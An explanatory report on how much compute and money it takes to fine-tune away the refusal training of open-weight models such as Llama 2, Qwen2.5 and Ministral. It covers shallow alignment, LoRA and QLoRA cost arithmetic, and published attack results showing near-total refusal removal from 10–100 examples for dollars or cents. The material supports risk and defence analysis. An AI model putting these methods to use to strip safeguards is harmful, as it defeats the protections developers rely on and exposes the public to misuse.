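# The compute and dollar cost of fine-tuning away safety training in open-weight language models

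## What safety training adds to a model, and what it means to remove it

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Meta's Llama models and those of the French company Mistral are well-known examples. Before releasing a chat version, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. Anyone who has the parameters can remove these refusals by training the model further. The computing time and money this takes are one measure of how much protection safety training still gives once a model is public.

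### From raw text to a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

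*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole training sequence for a family of models that Meta released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Pretraining used 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Meta chose not to remove toxic material from it, and a classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as more likely toxic than not. The paper's reasons are that unfiltered data can make a base model better at some later tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples afterwards to become reasonably safe. The finished model's refusals therefore had to come from the later stages of training.

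The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the model to answer prompts. Annotators wrote prompts with good replies, and Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 of these examples. Meta then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their preferences, and Meta trained the chat model towards answers with high scores. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons averaging about 800 tokens each, or roughly 1.1 billion tokens in total, which is less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. This comparison is loose because the reward model was trained directly on these pairs, while the chat model was trained on its own scored answers.

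Meta used three forms of safety training in these later stages. First, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe replies, and Meta added these to the instruction-tuning data. A few thousand of these demonstrations were enough, and the team then moved on to the second form, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety. In the third, context distillation, the model answered difficult prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, and Meta then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. More than 350 people also tested successive versions for weaknesses. On the 7B model, prompts that drew out a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour.

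In one example from the paper, an early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote a scam email requesting $10,000 when asked, while the version with safety reinforcement learning refused and explained why. The early version could already write persuasive letters, and nothing in the later training was designed to make the model worse at writing them.

### What a user gets with the weights

Besides relying on refusals, a company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why these protections fail once the parameters are public. A user can turn off any filter that comes with the model, run the model where no one is monitoring it, modify it and share copies. When outside testers found that an April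 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads when the paper appeared.

The same freedoms are the point of open release, because they let independent researchers study near-frontier models. They also leave safety training as almost the only safeguard that comes with the downloaded weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removal onerous. If that is right, it is much more useful to ask how much compute and money removal takes than whether it is possible.

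### Why refusals come away while knowledge stays

A refusal is a learned pattern of output, and in the models that researchers have examined, it depends largely on the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat model to none. When the researchers forced the base model to begin its reply with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, even though it had never had any safety training. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

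Safety training can pass a safety test merely by making the model likely to open with a refusal. To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat and base models token by token along harmful answers, and found that the two differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers for training do not write replies that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that almost always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written had it started to comply.

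Further training can shift those first tokens quickly. When the same team fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on harmful examples, the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence paper, still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, but it cites the 2024 work for the claim, which suggests that researchers widely accept the finding but doesn't provide a second measurement. Refusals can also weaken without an attack. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the observation that models often refuse far fewer harmful prompts after fine-tuning on data from a specialist field.

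*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The paper's evidence was a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on only 1,000 examples. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Thirteen of the examples showed a full or partial refusal, and these taught the model some caution, but not reliably. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

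*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the hypothesis, arguing that LIMA's tests mostly concerned conversational style, which cosmetic changes can greatly improve, and left open how reasoning improves with more training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tries to define the hypothesis more precisely by measuring how much added information a model needs to reach a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. But pretrained models could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and later training cut that by several orders of magnitude, so instruction tuning evidently makes abilities easier to reach.

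This objection is weaker than it seems when applied to removing refusals. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusals. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which did include safety, found that superficial changes account for a large part of alignment, especially in safety and reducing toxic output, though not for all of it. A person who starts from a chat model also inherits its instruction tuning. The developer has already paid to make the abilities accessible, so only the refusals have to be removed. Removing them cannot supply knowledge the model never had. If the pretraining data held nothing on a subject, the model will answer badly or make things up.

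### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. The published costs cover three types of fine-tuning, which differ mainly in the hardware they need.

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter and produces a new model as large as the original. During training, the hardware has to hold the model plus several working numbers for each parameter. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 gigabytes of memory, which requires a group of data-centre processors.

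LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. Hu, Shen and colleagues tested it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in *LoRA* (2021). Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which reduces the hardware needed, but training time fell by only about a quarter. The added matrices took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model, so they are easy to share, and anyone with the original model can attach them.

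QLoRA is LoRA applied to a model whose frozen parameters are stored at low precision, usually 4 bits each instead of 16. Dettmers and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and reported no loss of performance compared with 16-bit fine-tuning. Some researchers also use the name QLoRA for 8-bit storage, and others call the combination LoRA.

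### Units, and what counts as success

Papers state the size of a training run in GPU-hours or FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, so eight processors running for three hours make 24 GPU-hours. The amount of calculation in a GPU-hour depends on the processor, since a recent data-centre chip does far more in an hour than an older or consumer one. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A FLOP count measures the amount of calculation regardless of the hardware, but working out the price requires knowing which hardware was used.

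Researchers measure the outcome with two rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that a human or automatic judge counts as answered. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because a garbled or evasive reply may be neither a refusal nor an answer. Both rates depend on the choice of test questions and judge.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) report fine-tuning the model on one GPU with a budget of under $200. On RefusalBench, a test they wrote themselves, the original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) and the altered model refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an older test by other researchers. They also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's general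 abilities. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

Each of those details affects how to interpret the $200 figure. The same sum spent on a 7B model would be a weaker result, since a smaller model takes less compute to train and can do less for whoever misuses it. Reducing refusals from 95% to 50% might cost much less than reducing them to 0.6%. The ability scores matter because clumsy training can leave a model that refuses nothing but is also useless. General exams only partly check for this, because they test whether the model has kept its broad knowledge rather than how well it answers harmful requests.

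### Run cost and project cost

A cost figure can also refer to either the run cost, which is the price of the one training run that succeeded, or the project cost, which is everything spent to reach that run, including data, failed attempts, testing and labour. The best QLoRA chatbot took 24 hours to train on a single GPU, but Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models during the study. The 24 hours therefore cover only the last step of a much larger effort. Multiplying them by 1,000 would overstate the total, however, because many of the models were far smaller and many served to compare methods and data sets rather than to produce that chatbot.

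Lermen and colleagues' figure of under $200 falls between the two. It includes generating the training data as well as renting the GPU, so it is more than a run cost, but it excludes the cost of the researchers' time.

The first team to work out a method bears the project cost. Someone who repeats a known method with data already in hand pays little more than the run cost. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that others have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, so many users pay only for the download and a machine to run the model on.

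## How a training run becomes GPU-hours and dollars

The cost of a fine-tuning run is the GPU-hours it takes multiplied by the hourly rent of a GPU. The GPU-hours depend mainly on how much arithmetic the training needs, and the type of GPU depends mainly on how much memory the training needs. Anyone can estimate the arithmetic and memory from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The estimate is the same whether the text teaches a model to summarise court rulings or to stop refusing requests.

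### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large grids of parameters. To process one token, a computer multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter requires two FLOP. A forward pass, in which the model reads text and predicts the next token, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

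Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight model for writing code, explains that the backward pass requires two calculations for every layer of the model. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs. The computer uses the second result to work out the changes to the layer before it.

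The forward pass (2N) and the backward pass (4N) add up to 6N FLOP per token. For D tokens of training text, the compute C of a full fine-tuning run is

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this rule to compare training runs of very different sizes, and researchers still use it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, starts from the same factor of 6. D counts every token the model processes, so training on the same text three times instead of once triples D.

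The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. By the formula in *CWM*, attention adds 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is the length in tokens of the text the model processes at once, d is the model's width and L is its number of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For texts of 2,048 tokens, attention adds about 1.6 billion FLOP per token to the rule's 48 billion, or 3%. At 8,192 tokens, it adds 13%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also ignores attention because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute.

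A smaller error in the opposite direction comes from the table that turns tokens into numbers. Its parameters count towards a model's published size, but looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues leave the table out of N, though the reason they give is that the trends they measured were cleaner without it. In Llama 3 8B the table holds about half a billion parameters, so using the full 8 billion overstates the cost by about 7%. Neither error matters much for short training examples.

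### Why LoRA needs about a third less arithmetic

The small matrices that LoRA adds come in pairs, B and A, one pair for each original matrix W that it adapts. If x is the input to a layer and h is its output, then

h = Wx + BAx

W has d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B, so the number of trained parameters falls from d × k to r × (d + k). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the number falls from 16.8 million to about 66,000. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at the start of training.

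The saving in arithmetic is much smaller than the fall in trained parameters, because the computer still has to send every token through W, at 2N FLOP per token. It also has to carry the error signal back through W to reach the small matrices in earlier layers, which costs another 2N. The only large calculation it can skip is the one that finds how W itself should change. This leaves

C ≈ 4ND

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations for a single matrix and also finds that LoRA uses slightly more than two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning. The excess comes from the arithmetic on A and B, which adds about 0.6% in the example above, with a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8.

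In practice, LoRA's speedup can be smaller than the two rules predict. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, each GPU processed 32.5 tokens per second with full fine-tuning and 43.1 with LoRA, which is 1.33 times as fast rather than the predicted 1.5. GPUs spend some of their time moving data rather than doing arithmetic, and LoRA doesn't reduce all of that movement, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

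### One million tokens on an A100

Converting FLOP to time requires the speed of the processor. Manufacturers publish a peak speed, but no training run reaches it, because the processor often has to wait for data. The share it does reach is the utilisation, so

GPU-hours = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

where the speed is in FLOP per second and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

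A LoRA run on one million tokens could use 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each, read once. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 125 trillion at 40% utilisation. At that speed, fine-tuning an 8B model needs 4 × 8 billion × 1 million = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP and takes a little over 4 minutes. A 70B model needs 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP and takes 37 minutes, or 0.62 GPU-hours.

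These times leave out attention and count every parameter, including the lookup table. They hold only if the model fits in the GPU's memory and the first attempt works. They don't include the time to download the model, load it or test the result. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70B model takes up 140 gigabytes, and downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, half as long as the training itself.

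The least certain assumption is the utilisation. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) trained models of 100 billion parameters at 38 teraFLOP per second on each V100, the GPU that preceded the A100. That is about 30% of the V100's peak of 125. An older system they tested on a 40-billion-parameter model spread over two servers reached about 5 teraFLOP per second, less than 5% of the peak. Hu and colleagues' 32.5 tokens per second for full fine-tuning works out at about 34 teraFLOP per second, or 27%. The assumed 40% is higher than any of these older results, and a careless setup could do far worse. At 5% utilisation, the run on the 70B model would take 5 hours instead of 37 minutes.

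### What recomputation and low-precision storage add

The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that are needed in the backward pass. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, storing all the activations of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters took about 60 gigabytes of memory when it processed 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at a time. To save memory, many training runs store only some of the activations and recompute the rest when needed, which cut the requirement in this example to about 8 gigabytes.

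Recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, or 2ND FLOP. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the overhead at 33%, which matches adding 2ND to the 6ND of full fine-tuning. The same pass adds 50% to a LoRA run, which takes 4ND without recomputation. LoRA with recomputation therefore takes as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning without it. The table gives the time for one million tokens under the same assumptions as before. Times are in GPU-minutes because a single A100 could not hold either model for full fine-tuning.

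| Type of run | Compute | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4ND | 4.3 | 37 |
| LoRA with recomputation | 6ND | 6.4 | 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6ND | 6.4 | 56 |
| Full fine-tuning with recomputation | 8ND | 8.5 | 75 |

Storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits, as QLoRA does, doesn't reduce the arithmetic. The GPU converts each block of parameters back to 16 bits before multiplying, so it does the same multiplications plus the conversion. Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA took no longer than full fine-tuning in 16 bits. But full fine-tuning needs 1.5 times as much arithmetic as LoRA, so QLoRA could be as fast as full fine-tuning and still be slower than 16-bit LoRA.

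Their largest chatbot offers a rough check on the method. It had 65 billion parameters, and its training settings imply at most about 15 million tokens. The LoRA rule gives 4 × 10^18 FLOP for that, which an A100 at 40% utilisation would finish in about 9 hours, or 13 hours with recomputation. The actual run took 24 hours, probably on a slower GPU. That is two to three times as long as the simple rule predicts, and recomputation and a slower GPU could account for most of the difference. Such an estimate gives the right order of magnitude, but a real run can easily take several times as long.

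### Why memory decides the hardware

A GPU can't train a model that doesn't fit in its memory, however long it runs. For full fine-tuning, Rajbhandari and colleagues counted 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup that does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits and updates the parameters with Adam, a standard method. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) applies the same count to a model with 70 billion parameters.

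| What the hardware holds | Bytes per parameter | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, in 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients (how the error depends on each parameter), in 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| A more precise copy of the parameters, in 32 bits | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages for each parameter, in 32 bits | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The last two items make up the optimiser state, which takes three-quarters of the total. Activations need memory beyond that total. By the same count, an 8B model needs 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on the larger A100.

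Other published figures are lower. Dettmers and colleagues give more than 780 gigabytes for a 65B model, or 12 bytes per parameter, while the full count gives 1,040 gigabytes. Leaving out the 32-bit copy of the parameters would explain the difference exactly, though their total may have another basis. Hu and colleagues give 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, which is only about 7 bytes per parameter, so their setup must have stored much less for each one. The memory needed for full fine-tuning therefore depends on the precision of the stored numbers and the optimiser. Even at 7 bytes per parameter, a 70B model would need about 490 gigabytes, or at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs.

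At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs and leave no room for activations. Data-centre servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so the run would need two servers, or sixteen GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method divides the parameters, gradients and optimiser state among the GPUs, so none has to store a full copy. Mehta calculates that this would put 140 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs, which is still too much, or 70 on each of sixteen.

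Dividing the model this way makes the GPUs exchange more data. For a 70B model on eight GPUs, Mehta calculates that each GPU would send about 368 gigabytes per update, compared with 245 if each could hold a full copy. Slow connections leave GPUs idle, which lowers utilisation and raises GPU-hours. Another option is to move some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory, but Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfers back and forth took up to half the training time.

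### How LoRA and QLoRA shrink the requirement

Since LoRA never updates the original parameters, it needs gradients and optimiser state only for the small matrices A and B. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of fine-tuning for financial tasks, added 22 million trainable parameters to Llama 3 70B. At 16 bytes each, they take less than 0.4 gigabytes. Nearly all the remaining memory holds the frozen model, which takes 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, at 2 bytes per parameter. Compared with full fine-tuning, the memory for parameters, gradients and optimiser state falls by a factor of eight, while the arithmetic falls by only a third.

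Someone who can run a model can usually train it with LoRA as well. Thinking Machines notes that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as generating text with the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more. In its experiments on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning data sets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning when the added matrices had enough capacity for the data, but fell behind when the data set was too large for them.

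QLoRA reduces the memory taken by the frozen parameters, the largest remaining item. At 8 bits each, the parameters of a 70B model take 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take 35. *FinLoRA* lists slightly larger sizes, 75.8 and 37.9 gigabytes. An 8-bit version therefore nearly fills an 80-gigabyte GPU, while training a 4-bit version took 42.8 gigabytes in the *FinLoRA* tests. In the same tests, training Llama 3 8B took 30.9 gigabytes at 16 bits, 11.4 at 8 bits and 8.3 at 4 bits.

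The 35 gigabytes for a 4-bit model is a minimum, because the scaling factors needed to convert the parameters back from 4-bit form also take up space. Dettmers and colleagues compressed these factors from 0.5 to about 0.13 bits per parameter, which saved about 3 gigabytes on a 65B model. They still list their finished 65B chatbot at 41 gigabytes, compared with 32.5 for 4 bits per parameter alone.

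"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" breaks down the memory used to fine-tune a 7B model. The 4-bit model took about 5 gigabytes and the LoRA matrices took 26 megabytes. The gradients passed between layers took 567 megabytes for a single training example, but recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them reduced this to an average of 18 megabytes. Making the LoRA matrices smaller would save almost no memory, because they already take only about 0.5% as much as the frozen model.

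These savings allow training on much cheaper hardware. Dettmers and colleagues trained a 33B model in under 12 hours on a single consumer GPU. In *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor*, Ormerod and Kwako (2024) fine-tuned four small open-weight models to score school essays and short answers, using one 24-gigabyte A10 GPU. With 4-bit storage and one example at a time, Llama 3 8B used 5.8 gigabytes of memory and a 7B Mistral model used 4.7. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of the same Llama model would need more than twenty times as much.

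### From GPU-hours to dollars

The last step is to multiply the GPU-hours by the hourly rental price. Prices vary by provider, contract length and year, so the table below uses three round rates as illustrations rather than market prices for any particular year. The runs are the million-token examples on an A100 at 40% utilisation.

| Run | GPU-hours | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
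|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, LoRA | 0.07 | $0.07 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 70B, LoRA | 0.62 | $0.62 | $1.25 | $2.49 |
| 70B, LoRA with recomputation | 0.93 | $0.93 | $1.87 | $3.74 |

These figures stay small even under pessimistic assumptions. With recomputation and only 5% utilisation, the 70B run would take about 7.5 hours and cost $30 at the highest of the three rates. Training on ten million tokens instead of one would raise the cost to $300.

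The cost also depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a peak speed of about 989 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 3.2 times that of the A100. At the same 40% utilisation, it would finish the 70B LoRA run in 12 minutes instead of 37, so it would be cheaper if its hourly rent were less than 3.2 times the A100's. But faster chips can be harder to use fully. If the H100 reached only 30% utilisation where the A100 reached 40%, it would be 2.4 times as fast, and its rent would have to be less than 2.4 times the A100's to save money.

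A run's dollar cost is proportional to the GPU rental rate, so identical runs in 2023 and 2026 can have different costs. GPU-hours and the name of the chip allow a fairer comparison, and anyone can convert them to dollars at current rental rates.

Memory requirements can affect the bill more than the amount of arithmetic does. By the 6ND rule, full fine-tuning of a 70B model on one million tokens takes 0.93 GPU-hours, or $1.87 at $2 an hour. But the run needs the memory of about sixteen GPUs, and if the provider charges for at least an hour for each, the bill is $32. A 4-bit LoRA run with recomputation takes the same number of GPU-hours by the 6ND rule but fits on one GPU, so an hour's rent of $2 would cover it.

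## Reported costs of full fine-tuning on 7B and 13B models

Researchers who have removed refusals by full fine-tuning, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, report using no more than about two GPU-hours. The compute formula puts most of the runs at well under 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU, which suggests that much of the reported time went on something other than arithmetic.

### One GPU-hour for eight models

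*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang et al., 2023) reports that 100 harmful examples and one GPU-hour were enough to remove the refusals of eight chat models from five organisations. The researchers tested each model on 200 harmful questions from three categories absent from the training examples, and checked the replies with simple rules and then by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (the paper's "violation rate") and the average score on six tests of ability, including general knowledge, mathematics and reading comprehension.

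| Model | Attack success rate before | After | Ability score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
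| Vicuna 13B | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

The refusal rate of Llama 2 13B fell from 100% to 0.5%, assuming every reply that did not count as a violation was a refusal. The models that refused most reliably at the start were no harder to alter than the others. Two human raters put 76% of the altered Llama 2 13B's replies in the most harmful of five classes.

The average ability scores hardly changed, but seven of the eight models did slightly worse in mathematics, losing between 0.4 and 3.0 points on a test of school word problems. The exception was Falcon, which could solve only about 4% of the problems to begin with.

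The attack also worked with fewer than 100 examples. Llama 2 13B answered 93% of the test questions after training on 50 examples and all of them after training on 500. The training text was entirely in English, but the altered model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, so an attacker would not have to pay for separate training in those languages.

Yang and colleagues report tuning models "with 1 GPU hour" in their abstract and "within 1 GPU hour" in their introduction, and they give the same figure for both 7B and 13B models. They do not give a measured time for any single run, so the figure is best understood as a rounded upper bound.

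The 6ND formula supports this reading. The examples average about 180 words, or roughly 240 tokens, and the training settings imply that each 7B model processed about 600,000 tokens and each 13B model about 360,000. An A100 at 40% utilisation would finish either run in less than 4 minutes. According to an appendix, training took 100 to 200 updates to converge, which is more than those settings imply. But even if each of 200 updates used all 100 examples, training would take only 27 minutes for a 7B model and 50 minutes for a 13B model.

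### Why such a short run needs a large machine

Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning takes 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7B model and 208 for a 13B model, before counting activations, so neither fits on a single A100.

One GPU-hour on an eight-GPU server takes seven and a half minutes. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $2, and a full hour on the server costs $16. Renting such a server therefore costs very little, but anyone who wants to use their own hardware has to buy several data-centre GPUs first.

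The paper leaves the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70B parameters, for future work because of hardware limits. Training it needs about 1,120 gigabytes of memory by the same count, and the server had 640, though a setup that used less memory might have fit. Compute would not have been an obstacle, since training a 70B model on the 360,000 tokens used for the 13B models would take about 20 GPU-minutes.

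### Ten examples on Llama 2 7B

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used even less data, fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 7B on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They tested it on 330 harmful instructions based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the share that scored 5, meaning that the model had fully complied.

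The model fully complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before training. This rose to 50.0% after full fine-tuning on ten examples, 80.3% after 50 and 80.0% after 100. LoRA had about the same effect as full fine-tuning on the 100 examples, reaching 80.6%.

The model trained on 100 examples scored 95.6% on AdvBench, compared with 80.0% on Qi and colleagues' own test. The AdvBench judge only checks for stock refusal phrases, so it can count a useless reply as a success. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, and training on these raised the rate on their own test from 0% to as much as 72.1%. The content of the examples evidently matters more than their number. They also report that the altered models still performed well on harmless tasks.

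Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. The researchers trained the same model for one pass through each of three popular public data sets, after removing safety-related examples from two of them.

| Data set | Number of examples | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | about 50,000 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 14,624 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
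| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 80,000 | 0% | 18.8% |

With more aggressive settings, the rate after training on Alpaca reached 46.4%. A company that adapts a model to its own business can therefore remove part of the safety training unintentionally and at no extra cost.

The paper's description of its Llama 2 training omits the processor and run time, so the cost has to be estimated. If each example had 500 tokens, training would have processed 25,000 tokens for the ten-example run and 250,000 for the 100-example run. An A100 at 40% utilisation would do the arithmetic in about 8 and 84 seconds respectively, costing about half a cent and five cents at $2 an hour. These are lower limits, because the model needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs and takes far longer to download and load than to train.

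Under the same assumption about length, one pass through Alpaca would take about 2.3 GPU-hours. It needs 100 times as much computation as the run on 100 harmful examples and removes much less of the safety training.

A much-quoted price from this work, under $0.20, was for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, also applies that figure to Meta's safeguards. Fine-tuning Llama 2 could well cost less, but the brief gives no separate price for it.

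### Timed runs on newer models

In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against harmful fine-tuning. To test it, they first attacked three unprotected models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. Each run used two H200 GPUs, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

They compared two kinds of attack. In supervised fine-tuning, which Yang's and Qi's teams also used, the model learns to reproduce harmful answers supplied to it. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only the questions. The model writes several answers to each, and a reward model gives the harmful ones high scores.

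The GPU-hours in the paper's cost appendix match the run times in its main text. For example, the 7B reinforcement-learning run took 50 minutes on two GPUs, or 1.67 GPU-hours. The run times are measurements, apparently rounded to about five minutes. The table's last column is an estimate from the formula, assuming an H200 at 40% utilisation and 500 tokens per answer.

| Model | Attack | Reported GPU-hours | Estimated GPU-hours |
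|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Supervised | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | Supervised | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reinforcement learning | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 1.67 | 0.31 |
| Ministral 8B | Reinforcement learning | 1.83 | 0.36 |

The estimates for supervised fine-tuning use the 6ND rule and assume two passes through 4,000 examples. The 4,000 figure comes from the main text and fits the 500 updates in the cost appendix. Another appendix gives 15,000 examples, which would raise the 7B estimate to 0.44 GPU-hours.

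Reinforcement learning needs more arithmetic per token. Besides the 6ND for training, generating the answers takes about 2ND. Processing them again with a frozen copy of the original model, which keeps the altered model from diverging too far from it, takes about another 2ND, for a total of roughly 10ND. The settings imply about 12,800 answers.

All the measured runs took 5 to 20 times as long as these estimates. Loading the model, coordinating two GPUs and processing short texts in small batches all leave processors idle, and generating answers one token at a time uses a GPU especially poorly. The supervised run on the 8B model took 1.83 times as long as the one on the 3B model but needed about 2.7 times as much arithmetic, which suggests that part of the time was fixed overhead. At $4 per GPU-hour, the most expensive of the measured runs would cost about $7.

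Reinforcement learning and supervised training cost similar amounts but gave very different results. With reinforcement learning, the 7B model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a test of 313 harmful requests, rose from 5.8% to 78.6%, while its score on school mathematics only slipped from 89.4% to 89.2%. Feng and colleagues tried three strengths of supervised training. The gentlest kept the mathematics score at 87.6% but reached an attack success rate of only 30.0%. The two stronger versions reached 65.5% and 68.1%, but their mathematics scores fell to 33.2% and 49.4%.

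This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose supervised training barely changed the ability scores. Yang's team used different models and 100 hand-checked examples, while Feng's team used thousands of examples from a public data set. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but neither team tested which one does.

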